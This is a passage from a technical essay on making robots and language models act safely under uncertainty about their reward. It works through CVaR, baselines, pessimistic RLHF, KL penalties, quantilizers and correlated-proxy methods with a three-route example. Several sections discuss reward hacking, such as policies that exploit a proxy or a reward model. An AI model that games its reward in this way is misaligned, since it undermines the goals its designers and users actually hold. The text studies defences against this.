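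For the shortcut and the worst 20%, the best σ is 9. Only the lava hypothesis falls below it, by 29, so the formula gives 9 − 0.05 × 29 / 0.20 = 1.75, as before. The formula works for a finite list of hypotheses, where the more obvious definition (the average of all returns at or below the percentile) can fail. With a cut-off of 9, that definition would include the harmless hypothesis in full and give the shortcut about 7.3, compared with 5.35 for the known path, so the robot would wrongly take the shortcut.

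The maximisation over σ fits into the same linear programme as the search over policies:

maximise σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢzᵢ

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ · x and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every hypothesis i

plus the flow constraints on x

Each zᵢ is the shortfall under hypothesis i. Shortfalls lower the objective, so the solver makes each one as small as the constraints allow, which is max(0, σ − rᵢ · x). The CVaR problem can be solved in polynomial time because it needs only a continuous variable for each hypothesis, rather than the yes-or-no variable that the percentile rule needs.

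The programme can return a random mixture of policies. In the three-route example, the mixture with the highest CVaR over the worst 20% takes the shortcut 40% of the time and the known path 60% of the time. Its CVaR is 3.25, compared with 2.75 for the known path alone. The known path does relatively badly when the terrain is valuable, which is when the shortcut does best, so a mixture partly protects against the bad case for each.

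### Mixing the mean and the tail

A robot that considers only the worst share of the posterior has no reason to do well in the rest. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), therefore combines both quantities:

maximise λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

The parameter λ ranges from 0 to 1. The robot maximises expected reward when λ is 1 and CVaR when λ is 0. The mean return is linear in the visitation frequencies, so the whole objective fits into the programme above. Problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds to solve on a laptop. In the three-route example, with CVaR computed over the worst 5%, the robot stays put if λ is below about 0.16, takes the known path if λ is between about 0.16 and 0.88, and takes the shortcut if λ is higher.

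Brown and colleagues first tried the method on a factory with many machines, each of which passes through four states as it ages. In each state, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, and that chance grows with age. They sampled 2,000 reward functions from a prior, without any demonstrations, and measured CVaR over the worst 1%.

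With λ = 1, the factory never replaces anything, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. With λ = 0, it always replaces parts in the oldest state and replaces them with some probability in the two states before that. Intermediate values of λ greatly improve CVaR for a small loss in average return. In a factory with many machines, the replacement probability can be read as the fraction of machines whose parts are replaced. The costs of replacing parts and of keeping them are both uncertain, so a factory that replaces some and keeps others is less exposed if either cost turns out to be unexpectedly high.

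### Why a cautious robot crosses the red cells

In the second experiment, Brown and colleagues returned to the grid described in the first section, where the one demonstration covers only white cells and the shortest way out from the top right runs through red. They drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and took the worst 5% as the tail. They tried a plain version of BROIL, which measures a policy's return, and a demonstrator-relative version, which subtracts the demonstrator's return under the same reward hypothesis.

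With λ = 0, the plain version took a shortcut through a red cell, while the demonstrator-relative version avoided all red cells.

The reason is that the robot doesn't know the cost of white cells either. Suppose the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red, the detour crosses six white cells, and the demonstrator crossed five white cells. Consider two extreme hypotheses:

| | Both colours costly (white −10, red −12) | Only red costly (white −1, red −20) |
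|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −32 | −22 |
| Detour | −60 | −6 |
| Demonstrator | −50 | −5 |
| Shortcut minus demonstrator | +18 | −17 |
| Detour minus demonstrator | −10 | −1 |

The shortcut has the better worst-case return, −32 compared with −60 for the detour, because leaving quickly is safest if every cell carries a large penalty. After we subtract the demonstrator's return, the detour is better, at −10 compared with −17. The demonstrator would also have done badly if white cells carried a large penalty, so most of the loss from white cancels, but none of the loss from red does because the demonstrator never touched red.

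A robot that guards against the worst 5% avoids whatever lowers its return in the tail, here mostly the number of steps, so it may not avoid what is unfamiliar. The demonstrator-relative version stays off unknown ground because it treats the demonstrator's behaviour as the safe point of comparison. In the three-route example, if the demonstrator took the known path, a robot using this version to guard against the worst 5% would take it too, because that path has a relative return of 0, compared with −6 for staying put and −19 for the shortcut.

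The plain version also departed from the demonstration in one state that the demonstration covered. Brown and colleagues attribute this to their model of the demonstrator, which allowed for occasional mistakes. When they assumed a more reliable demonstrator, the robot copied every demonstrated action.

"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" compares BROIL with the maximin linear programme of Syed, Bowling and Schapire. The linear programme's policy avoided red cells but often took a long time to reach the exit, because it was also optimised to match the demonstrator's feature counts. BROIL did better on both average return and CVaR, but the paper scored every policy on the posterior that BROIL had optimised for, which gave BROIL an advantage.

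### Extending the method to continuous control

The linear programme needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a policy gradient method, which adjusts a policy's parameters in small steps to make successful actions more likely. Each round works as follows:

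1. The agent runs its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. It scores these trajectories under every reward hypothesis and estimates the policy's return under each.
3. It finds σ by trying each of those returns in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.
4. It updates the policy, giving extra weight to hypotheses whose return is at or below σ.

The objective multiplies the posterior probability of each hypothesis in the tail by λ + (1 − λ)/q, and that of every other hypothesis by λ. With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.05 (the worst 5%), those factors are 10.5 and 0.5. The agent scores the same trajectories under each hypothesis, so considering more hypotheses takes more computation but no extra experience in the environment.

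Javed and colleagues began with three tasks in which they specified the distribution over rewards. In one, a robot moves towards a goal and can cut through a grey region. The reward for entering the region is +5 on average, but there is a 5% chance that it is −500. The robot went straight through when λ was high but almost entirely avoided the region when λ was low. A cart and a robot arm also became more cautious as λ fell. Training was unstable near λ = 0. Although CVaR is the only objective at λ = 0, the policy trained with that setting in the grey-region task had a worse CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2.

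They then tested robots that learned from a few comparisons between demonstrations. One robot had to collect litter and stay out of a grey border. Another was an arm that had to reach a target without entering a region that never appeared close to the goal in training. These tests provide a comparison that the Lavaland experiments lacked, because two of the methods inferred a posterior in the same way and differed in how they used it:

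| Task | Measure | Posterior mean reward | Mean and CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litter (worst 5%, λ = 0.8) | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| | Steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arm (worst 10%, λ = 0.15) | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| | Steps in the unknown region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In the litter task, the mean reward gave standing on white ground about as much weight as picking up litter, because the robot usually stayed on white ground in the better demonstrations. The averaging robot could therefore earn reward without collecting much. Many individual hypotheses gave white ground a negative weight, so the cautious robot couldn't rely on it and collected litter instead. In a third task, the Atari game *Boxing*, the cautious agent landed an average of 23.9 more hits than it received, while none of the five other methods averaged above 1.7. The averaging agent focused on hitting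 its opponent and neglected the risk of being hit.

These gains are large, but for the litter and boxing tasks Javed and colleagues report results from the best λ they tried, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ that way. The arm test also counts time in the unknown region as a failure. If that region had turned out to be valuable, avoiding it would have reduced the true reward.

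### A navigation study with a different measure

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) sets each feature weight separately instead of using a percentile or CVaR. The method calculates the entropy of the weight's posterior distribution, a measure of spread, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the entropy reaches a threshold, the robot uses the lowest possible value of that weight. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean.

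They tested a simulated ground vehicle in a village with grass, asphalt and mud. A person had driven it almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. Each weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gave 64 reward functions. The study compared a uniform and an informed prior with a standard method that left the mud weight at zero. On three test routes, the share of time spent in mud and the path length were:

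| Reward model | Time in mud | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 21%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
| Informed prior | 6%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |
| Standard method | 31%, 17%, 90% | 327, 267, 465 |

The new method kept the vehicle out of the mud, though its path on the second route was about 60% longer. But the cautious part of the method did not affect these results. No weight's entropy reached the threshold of 0.99 (the highest was 0.981), so the robot used the posterior mean throughout. It avoided mud because the mean weight for mud was negative, which the allowed values made likely, since a uniform distribution over −2, −1, 0 and 1 has a mean of −0.5. The study is therefore evidence for averaging with a pessimistic prior. With a threshold of 0.95, the uniform-prior robot would have assigned −2 to both grass and mud.

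### Who chooses the tail share?

The three-route robot stays put if the designer optimizes for the worst 5% and takes the known path if she optimizes for the worst 7%. Few people would have a firm reason to prefer one number over the other. The published experiments don't establish a standard choice either, because the reported values of λ ranged from 0.15 to 0.8 across three tasks. Brown and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who can calculate the policies for several values of λ and compare their average and tail returns. This is easier than choosing a number in the abstract, and it shows when giving up a little average return would greatly improve the tail return.

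Someone who favours averaging could object, as in the section on expected reward, that the returns should already reflect any extra aversion to bad outcomes. For the shortcut, CVaR over the worst 20% has the same effect as raising the probability of lava from 5% to 25%, even if the designer believes that 5% is right. But she may find it easier to choose to focus on the worst fifth of outcomes than to decide exactly how bad an unfamiliar disaster would be.

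### Can samples support a 1% tail?

A small share also requires many samples for a reliable estimate. In the machine experiment, 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions. Suppose the lava hypothesis had a probability of 0.5% and the shortcut returned at least 9 otherwise. The shortcut's true average over the worst 1% would be −5.5. A set of 2,000 independent samples would contain 10 lava samples on average, but 7 or 13 would be common. With 7, the estimate would be about −1, and with 13, about −10. As with maximin, the estimate is even less reliable if the planner chose the policy using the same samples.

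Bounding the 99th percentile of regret with 95% confidence requires at least 299 independent samples, because the largest of N samples is at or above that percentile with probability at least 1 − 0.99ᴺ. The formula for the rank uses a normal approximation, which becomes less reliable in the tail. Brown and Niekum bound its error by 0.7655 / √(Nα(1 − α)). For the 99th percentile and 2,000 samples, that is 0.17, so the true confidence of a nominal 95% bound could be as low as 78%. The actual error is usually much smaller, and an exact binomial calculation avoids it. Brown and Niekum also keep only one Markov chain sample in every few, to bring the samples closer to independence.

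More computing time can fix all of these problems, but it can't correct the posterior. In the three-route example, the 5% probability of lava came largely from the prior. If the designer had set it at 0.5% and moved the difference to the harmless hypothesis, CVaR over the worst 20% would be about 8.3 for the shortcut and 4.3 for the known path, so the robot would take the shortcut. Drawing more samples from that posterior would only make it more certain of that choice.

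## Staying close to what was seen in training

The 5% probability of lava came mostly from a prior that nobody could check, but the designer saw how the robot behaved in training before she released it. One view is that outcomes like those in training are therefore the best guide to what she accepts, and the robot should depart from them only with good reason. The behaviour seen in training then serves as the baseline or the reference policy.

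### The arbitrary zero point

Worst-case planning has a flaw that a baseline can repair. Suppose we add 10 to the return of every route under the lava hypothesis:

| Route | Harmless | Valuable | Lava, plus 10 | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Known path | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 9 | 12 | −10 | −10 |

If the terrain is lava, staying put is still 1 better than the known path and 20 better than the shortcut, so preferences under this hypothesis are unchanged. But the maximin robot now takes the known path instead of staying put, as do robots using CVaR over the worst 5% or a percentile objective at 99% confidence. An averaging robot's choice doesn't change, because every route's average rises by 0.5. Neither does the choice under minimax regret, because the best available return also rises by 10.

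No amount of the usual evidence can determine the right additive constant for the reward. A person who compares two trajectories gives information only about the difference between their rewards, and the constant cancels in that difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their reward posterior stays the same if every feature vector in the training environment shifts by the same amount.

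They illustrate the problem with two actions. If the designer shifts the features so that those of the second action are all zero, that action returns 0 under every sample. The robot then always picks it unless the first action is better under every sample. The same trick works on the three routes. Subtracting the known path's return under each hypothesis gives:

| Route | Harmless | Valuable | Lava | Lowest return |
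|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | −6 | −4 | 1 | −6 |
| Known path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 8 | −19 | −19 |

The known path is now the maximin choice. If we subtract the shortcut's return instead, maximin picks the shortcut, whose lowest return is 0, compared with −8 for the known path and −12 for staying put. No route beats another under all three hypotheses, so maximin picks whichever route serves as the baseline. The maximin robot stayed put in the original table because staying put had a return of 0 in every column.

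### Three reference points

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards are relative and need a reference point. They tried three:

- The initial state. The features of the starting state become zero, so the starting state has the same value under every sample. When the samples disagree strongly about everything else, the robot stays where it is, or tries to.
- The training feature counts. The robot subtracts, under each sample, the return of the behaviour that the proxy reward produced in training. By default, it tries to reproduce the feature counts it had there.
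- The log normaliser. The robot subtracts log Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)), where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ (an integral if there is a continuum of them). What remains is the log probability of a trajectory for an agent that prefers better trajectories exponentially. The robot therefore looks for trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every sample.

To apply the second reference point to the three-route example, suppose the robot reached the target in four steps over familiar ground in training. With the weights from the first section, that behaviour returns 8 if the terrain is harmless, 6 if it is valuable and 1 if it is lava. The lowest returns relative to each reference point are:

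| Reference point | Stay put | Known path | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0 | −1 | −20 | Stay put |
| Training feature counts | −8 | −2 | −21 | Known path |
| Log normaliser | −12.0 | −8.0 | −20.3 | Known path |

Relative to training, the known path's return is exactly −2 under all three hypotheses, because the path takes two more steps than the robot took in training and otherwise has the same feature counts. The target's value differs between hypotheses, but this difference cancels because the robot reached the target in training too. The unfamiliar cell's value also differs, and that difference remains in the shortcut's return. Subtracting a baseline thus removes the uncertainty that a route shares with it, which is also why the demonstrator-relative version of CVaR avoided the red cells.

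The values in the third row are almost exactly the negatives of the three routes' largest regrets, which were 12, 8 and 20. The largest term dominates the sum of exponentials in this example, so the log normaliser is close to the best available return, and subtracting it turns maximin into something close to minimax regret. The log normaliser and the best return can differ more in an environment with many similar trajectories.

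In the internal comparison that preceded the Lavaland experiments, the training feature counts worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. Although the test maps contained a new terrain, the robot could usually find a trajectory much like one from training. The researchers expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. In this test, 95% of the ground was familiar, which favours the training feature counts.

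### Pessimism when learning from comparisons

A similar baseline appears in the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the case in which the reward is linear in known features. The usual procedure finds the weights ŵ that make the observed comparisons most likely, and then optimises as if ŵ were the truth. Their alternative, pessimistic maximum likelihood, keeps every weight vector w that satisfies

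√((w − ŵ)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (w − ŵ)) ≤ f

The matrix Σ summarizes how the paired responses differed across the comparisons. It is the average of ddᵀ over all comparisons, where d is the difference between the two responses' features. If the responses often differed in a feature, Σ is large for that feature and the plausible values of its weight lie in a narrow range. The small constant λ keeps the range finite for features that never differed, and f depends on the number of comparisons and the desired confidence.

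The planner then evaluates a policy with average features μ by its worst case over this set, relative to a reference vector v. This worst case has an exact formula:

min over w of w · (μ − v) = ŵ · (μ − v) − f × √((μ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ − v))

The last term is a penalty for distance from v, and it is larger in directions that the comparisons rarely covered. Suppose the features vary independently and λ is negligible. If a feature differed by 1 in only 1% of comparisons, the penalty for departing from v in that feature is ten times what it would be if the feature had differed by 1 in every comparison. For a feature that never varied, such as lava, Zhu and colleagues' suggested λ makes the penalty a fixed multiple of the largest weights the designer allows, and more comparisons of the same kind do not reduce it.

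The reference vector v is necessary because comparisons provide evidence only about differences in reward between responses. In their example, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides evidence about the second weight but not the first, which adds the same amount to both rewards. If v is zero, the penalty for the first response can become arbitrarily large as λ shrinks, because the worst case includes a very low value for the shared feature. If v is (1, 0), the shared feature cancels and the distance is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting v to the feature vector that occurs most often in the data.

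With n comparisons and k features, and the suggested λ, the resulting policy satisfies

shortfall from the best policy ≤ constant × √((k + log(1/δ)) / n) × distance from v to the best policy's features

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the distance is the square root in the penalty term. The guarantee is useful only if that distance is moderate, which is the coverage condition: the comparisons must have tested the ways in which the best policy differs from v. They need not have tested anything else. The same bound holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the agent does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. If the best policy crosses terrain that no comparison tested, the bound is too loose to help.

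Without pessimism, more data may not help either. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which an agent that treats ŵ as correct has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above one. The pessimistic agent's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because it discounts actions that are rare in the data. This single constructed problem shows that the usual procedure can fail, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

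Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a distance of the same form for language models. They measure how far a response lies from those the model produced before reinforcement learning, in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers by this measure. This gives some support to treating unfamiliarity as a warning sign, at least in a representation built for the purpose.

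### Why a worst case can become a penalty

The exact formula above requires linear rewards, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be directly applicable when the reward model is a neural network. In practice, developers of language models usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting version during training. This penalty is mathematically equivalent to guarding against an adversary who alters the reward, although it has no explicit term for uncertainty about the reward.

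For a single decision, let π(a) be the probability with which a policy takes action a, and let π₀(a) be the reference policy's probability. An adversary can lower the reward of each action by an amount Δ(a), or raise it by making Δ(a) negative, as long as

Σ π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1

A higher β means a weaker adversary. The policy loses Σ π(a)Δ(a) on average. To find the largest possible loss, we subtract a quantity that doesn't depend on the adversary:

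Σ π(a)Δ(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

= (1/β) Σ π(a) log(π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) / π(a))

≤ (1/β) log Σ π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 0

The step to the third line holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The adversary can reach 0 exactly by choosing Δ(a) = (1/β) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which lowers the reward of whatever the policy does more often than the reference policy. Therefore

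worst-case reward = Σ π(a)r(a) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty commonly used in RLHF.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) obtains results of this kind by convex duality, and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) describes the sets of reward functions that correspond to KL and a related family of penalties. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) shows the converse, that when the transition probabilities are known, planning for the worst reward in a set is equivalent to ordinary planning with a penalty equal to the largest loss the adversary can inflict on the policy. Policy iteration then converges as fast as it does without the adversary.

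The equivalence also lets a designer calculate how much protection a penalty gives. Suppose a trusted policy takes the known path 90% of the time, stays put 9% and takes the shortcut 1%. The average returns are 5.35 for the known path, 0 for staying put and 8.0 for the shortcut, and the robot optimises them with a KL penalty. With β = 1, it takes the shortcut 14% of the time. The corresponding adversary can lower the shortcut's return by at most log(1/0.01) = 4.6, but lava would lower it by 28. To protect against a drop that large, the designer would have to reduce β to about 0.16, and the robot would then take the shortcut less than 2% of the time.

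The reference policy alone determines how much the adversary can lower each action's reward. The adversary can lower it more for actions that are rare under that policy, even if there is good evidence that they are safe, and less for common actions, even if there is good evidence that they are harmful.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer directly limits departures from a base policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, motivates it with the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. The quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy reward, takes the top share q of the base policy's probability, and chooses at random within that share. If the base is a set of recorded demonstrations, the quantilizer imitates only those whose proxy reward is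 in the top q.

With the trusted policy above and q = 10%, the top tenth consists of the shortcut's 1% and 9 of the known path's 90 percentage points. The robot therefore takes the shortcut 10% of the time and the known path 90%.

Now let c(a) be a cost that the proxy reward leaves out. It can be any function at all, provided that it is never negative. A quantilizer's probability of taking an action is at most 1/q times the base policy's probability, so

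expected cost = Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a)c(a)

For example, if the terrain is lava, staying put costs 0, the known path costs 1 and the shortcut costs 20. The trusted policy's expected cost is 1.1, so the bound at q = 10% is 1.1 / 0.1 = 11. The actual expected cost at q = 10% is 2.9.

To use this bound, the designer needs a base policy with low expected harm, but not a reward posterior or a list of hypotheses. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million trips, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000. The bound is also little reassurance if the proxy is so bad that the highest-ranked actions are mostly harmful, because the agent samples from those actions.

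Repeated decisions weaken the bound quickly. A robot that quantilizes ten successive choices at q = 50% can make some trajectories 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to whole sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

### Correlated proxies

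Penalties and quantilizers need an assumption about how wrong the proxy could be. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base this assumption on how designers choose proxies. A designer who wants to reduce commuting times might reward high average speed, because under normal human driving higher speeds usually mean shorter commutes. They call a reward function an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Outside those states and actions, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy gets.

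They prove that an agent can improve the true reward if it maximises the proxy minus a penalty based on the χ² divergence. For visitation frequencies x and x₀ that each add up to 1,

χ² = Σ x₀ (x/x₀)² − 1

Their penalty differs from the usual one in RLHF in two ways. First, it compares visitation frequencies instead of action probabilities. If a robot makes one unusual turn onto lava and then acts exactly as the reference policy would, its actions depart from that policy only once, but it keeps visiting states that the reference policy never visits.

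The other difference is that χ² grows much faster than KL for rare behaviour. For a policy that always takes one action, the largest reduction in that action's reward that each method allows for, in units of the method's own strength setting, is:

| Reference probability of the action | KL penalty | Square root of χ² | Quantilizer's cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 3 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 9.9 | 100 |
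| One in a million | 13.8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A KL penalty strong enough to guard against a disaster in a rare situation must also tightly restrict behavior in common ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In all four, penalising changes in visitation frequencies gave higher true reward than penalising changes in action probabilities. The χ² version was less sensitive than the KL version to the penalty's strength and often achieved higher true reward.

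In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) turn the same assumption into a maximin problem by maximising the lowest return over all reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy. They give these functions the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. Fixing the mean makes the reference policy the baseline from which return is measured, and fixing the standard deviation sets the unit.

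The worst case then has a short derivation. In standard units, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, we can write

true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × e

where e is the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Under the reference policy, e averages zero. A policy that departs from it could end up mostly where e is negative, but the average of e cannot fall below −√(χ² − P²), where P is the policy's average proxy reward. Therefore

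improvement in true reward ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

With the trusted policy above, the average returns as the proxy, and a correlation of r = 0.9, the bound is +0.19 for always taking the known path and −2.5 for always taking the shortcut. The shortcut would be a guaranteed improvement only if the correlation exceeded 0.98.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues on the same four tasks and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The worst-case figures are in standard units and exclude situations the reference policy never visits. Higher figures are better throughout.

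| Task | True reward: reference | True reward: χ² penalty | True reward: maximin | Worst case: χ² penalty | Worst case: maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

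The maximin policies earned more true reward than the reference policy on all five tasks, while the policies trained with the χ² penalty earned less than the reference policy on the pandemic task. But the maximin policies earned less true reward than the χ² policies on three of the five tasks. Each method also had an advantage in tuning. The researchers chose the maximin method's value of r using the worst-case measure, which the method itself optimises. They tuned the χ² penalty using the true reward, which a designer would not know.

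The reference policy has a worst-case score of 0 by construction, so a perfect optimiser could always have achieved at least 0 by copying it. All the maximin policies in the table have worst-case scores below 0, so the theorem didn't guarantee an improvement on any of the five tasks, even though the true reward did improve.

A version restricted to linear rewards did better on this point. Its worst case was +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic when the adversary could use only the proxy's features. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the adversary could use the true reward's features, some of which the proxy left out.

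The maximin policy's performance depends heavily on r. In the tomato grid, where the reference policy earned 6.0, the maximin policy earned between 6.7 and 8.2 when r was between 0.2 and 0.6, but about 1 or less when r was 0.1 or at least 0.7. In the traffic task, it beat the reference policy at only two of the r values with reported results, 0.3 and 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, because nobody can measure the correlation without knowing the true reward.

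### Poor, missing and restrictive baselines

Every method here inherits the faults of its baseline. For example, a maximin robot that uses the known path as its baseline takes that path even if the terrain is lava, in which case the path returns −1 and staying put would have been better. Behaviour in training may also include harm that the designer overlooked. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to the base policy, so an agent can avoid reward hacking and still perform badly if the base policy performs badly.

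A baseline that makes a robot cautious when it can repeat familiar behaviour can also make it bolder when it can't. Suppose a rockfall blocks the known path after deployment, and lava is less harmful than before, so that the shortcut returns −6 under that hypothesis. A robot that compares returns with its starting point stays put. But staying put can be 8 worse than the four-step trip from training, while the shortcut is at most 7 worse, so a robot that uses that trip as its baseline drives onto the unfamiliar terrain.

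Recognising unfamiliar behaviour is difficult. Liu and colleagues train a neural network to estimate how much more often a policy visits each situation than the reference policy does. When they trained this network more thoroughly in the traffic task, the policy with the χ² penalty spent about half as much time in situations the reference policy never visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network didn't flag any such situations, and Liu and colleagues suspect it may be unable to detect rare ones.

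Staying close to even a good baseline limits how much an agent can improve on it. Miao and colleagues object that the usual KL penalty, which applies to each token (a word or part of a word), restricts language models too much and leads to worse results. Quantilizers are restricted because the bound on the harm they can do applies equally to the benefits. If the base policy finds an excellent plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% finds it at most once in 10,000.

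## Comparing reward functions that have no common scale

Subtracting a baseline fixes the zero point of each reward hypothesis but not its unit. Suppose we divide every reward under the lava hypothesis by 20, so that the known path returns −0.05 and the shortcut returns −1. A robot that knew this hypothesis to be true would behave as before, because staying put is still best and the shortcut is still 20 times as bad as the known path. But the shortcut's largest regret falls from 20 to 1, so minimax regret now selects the shortcut instead of the known path.

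If we multiply the lava rewards by 10 instead, the known path returns −10 and the shortcut −200. The average returns become 4.9 for the known path and −1.0 for the shortcut, so an averaging robot switches from the shortcut to the known path. Both changes matter because the evidence often doesn't rule out such rescaling.

### What choices reveal about scale

Suppose a person compares complete trajectories and never makes a mistake. Her answers depend only on which trajectory has the higher return, so multiplying the reward function by any positive number doesn't change them. Asking her about gambles reveals more. If she is indifferent between one trajectory and a coin toss between two others, we learn that its return is halfway between theirs, but we still don't learn the reward function's scale.

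Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a fixed environment, preferences over all such gambles leave exactly three things open: the rewards of transitions that nobody can reach, a positive factor, and a change called potential shaping. Under potential shaping, the agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state that has the same value at every starting state. Along a trajectory, each bonus cancels against the next, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Potential shaping therefore shifts all returns under a hypothesis by the same amount, like the shifts in the previous section. (A planner that takes a separate minimum at every step can also be affected by the intermediate bonuses, which cancel only when it adds up a whole trajectory under one hypothesis.)

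A person who sometimes picks the worse trajectory can reveal more about her reward function than one who never does. In the noisy-choice model from the first section, the log odds that she picks the better trajectory equal β times the difference in return, so her error rate carries information about the size of that difference. Skalse and colleagues show that if β is known, noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine the scale of the reward. If she also compares fragments of trajectories, down to single transitions, her choices determine the reward of every possible transition exactly.

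However, her choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in reward. Halving all the rewards and doubling β predicts the same behaviour, so a designer who has to guess β is also guessing the scale of the rewards. Her error rate also doesn't reveal the size of the difference if she errs 5% of the time regardless of what is at stake. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise don't reveal it either, and that their results assume unlimited data.

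Large differences in reward are especially hard to measure from noisy choices. With β = 1, a person errs about once in 150 comparisons when the difference is 5, and about once in 22,000 when it is 10. Telling a difference of 10 from one of 20 would take impractically many comparisons. Noisy choices are therefore least informative about how bad a disaster would be, which is what most affects the cautious rules.

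### Which rules depend on the unit

The table below shows whether a rule's choice can ever change when we add a separate constant to the returns under each hypothesis, or multiply them by a separate positive factor. It also gives each rule's choice in the three-route example. The last row measures returns relative to the robot's four-step trip in training, which returned 8, 6 and 1 under the three hypotheses.

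| Rule | Can shifts change the choice? | Can rescaling? | Original table | Lava ÷ 20 | Lava × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | No | Yes | Shortcut | Shortcut | Known path |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Known path | Shortcut | Known path |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | Stay put | Stay put | Stay put |
| Percentile, 90% | Yes | Yes | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| CVaR, worst 20% | Yes | Yes | Known path | Shortcut | Known path |
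| Maximin relative to training | No | Yes | Known path | Shortcut | Stay put |

Maximin's choice stays the same here only because staying put returns 0 under every hypothesis, and multiplying by a positive factor cannot turn the shortcut's loss under the lava hypothesis into a gain. The last row applies the same rule with a different zero point. Rescaling the lava hypothesis can then make the robot take any of the three routes. The 90% percentile still leaves out the lava hypothesis.

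For a robot that averages over reward functions, scale and probability are interchangeable because only their product affects the average. Multiplying the lava rewards by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the odds of lava by 10, which would raise its probability from 5% to about 34%. The robot can therefore choose the wrong route even if the designer estimates the probability of lava perfectly, because the rewards are in a poorly chosen unit.

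### Fixing the unit in advance

In the three-route example, a step is a natural unit because its weight is −1 under every hypothesis. A designer who believes that a step is equally bad whichever hypothesis is true can reject the division by 20, because it would change the step's weight to −0.05 under the lava hypothesis alone. But she could just as well use the target as the unit. Setting the target's weight to 12 under every hypothesis multiplies the rewards by 1.2 under the valuable hypothesis and by 2.4 under the lava hypothesis. The averaging robot still takes the shortcut, but the shortcut's lead over the known path falls from 2.65 to 1.56. The robot's good behavior in training gives no reason to prefer one unit to the other.

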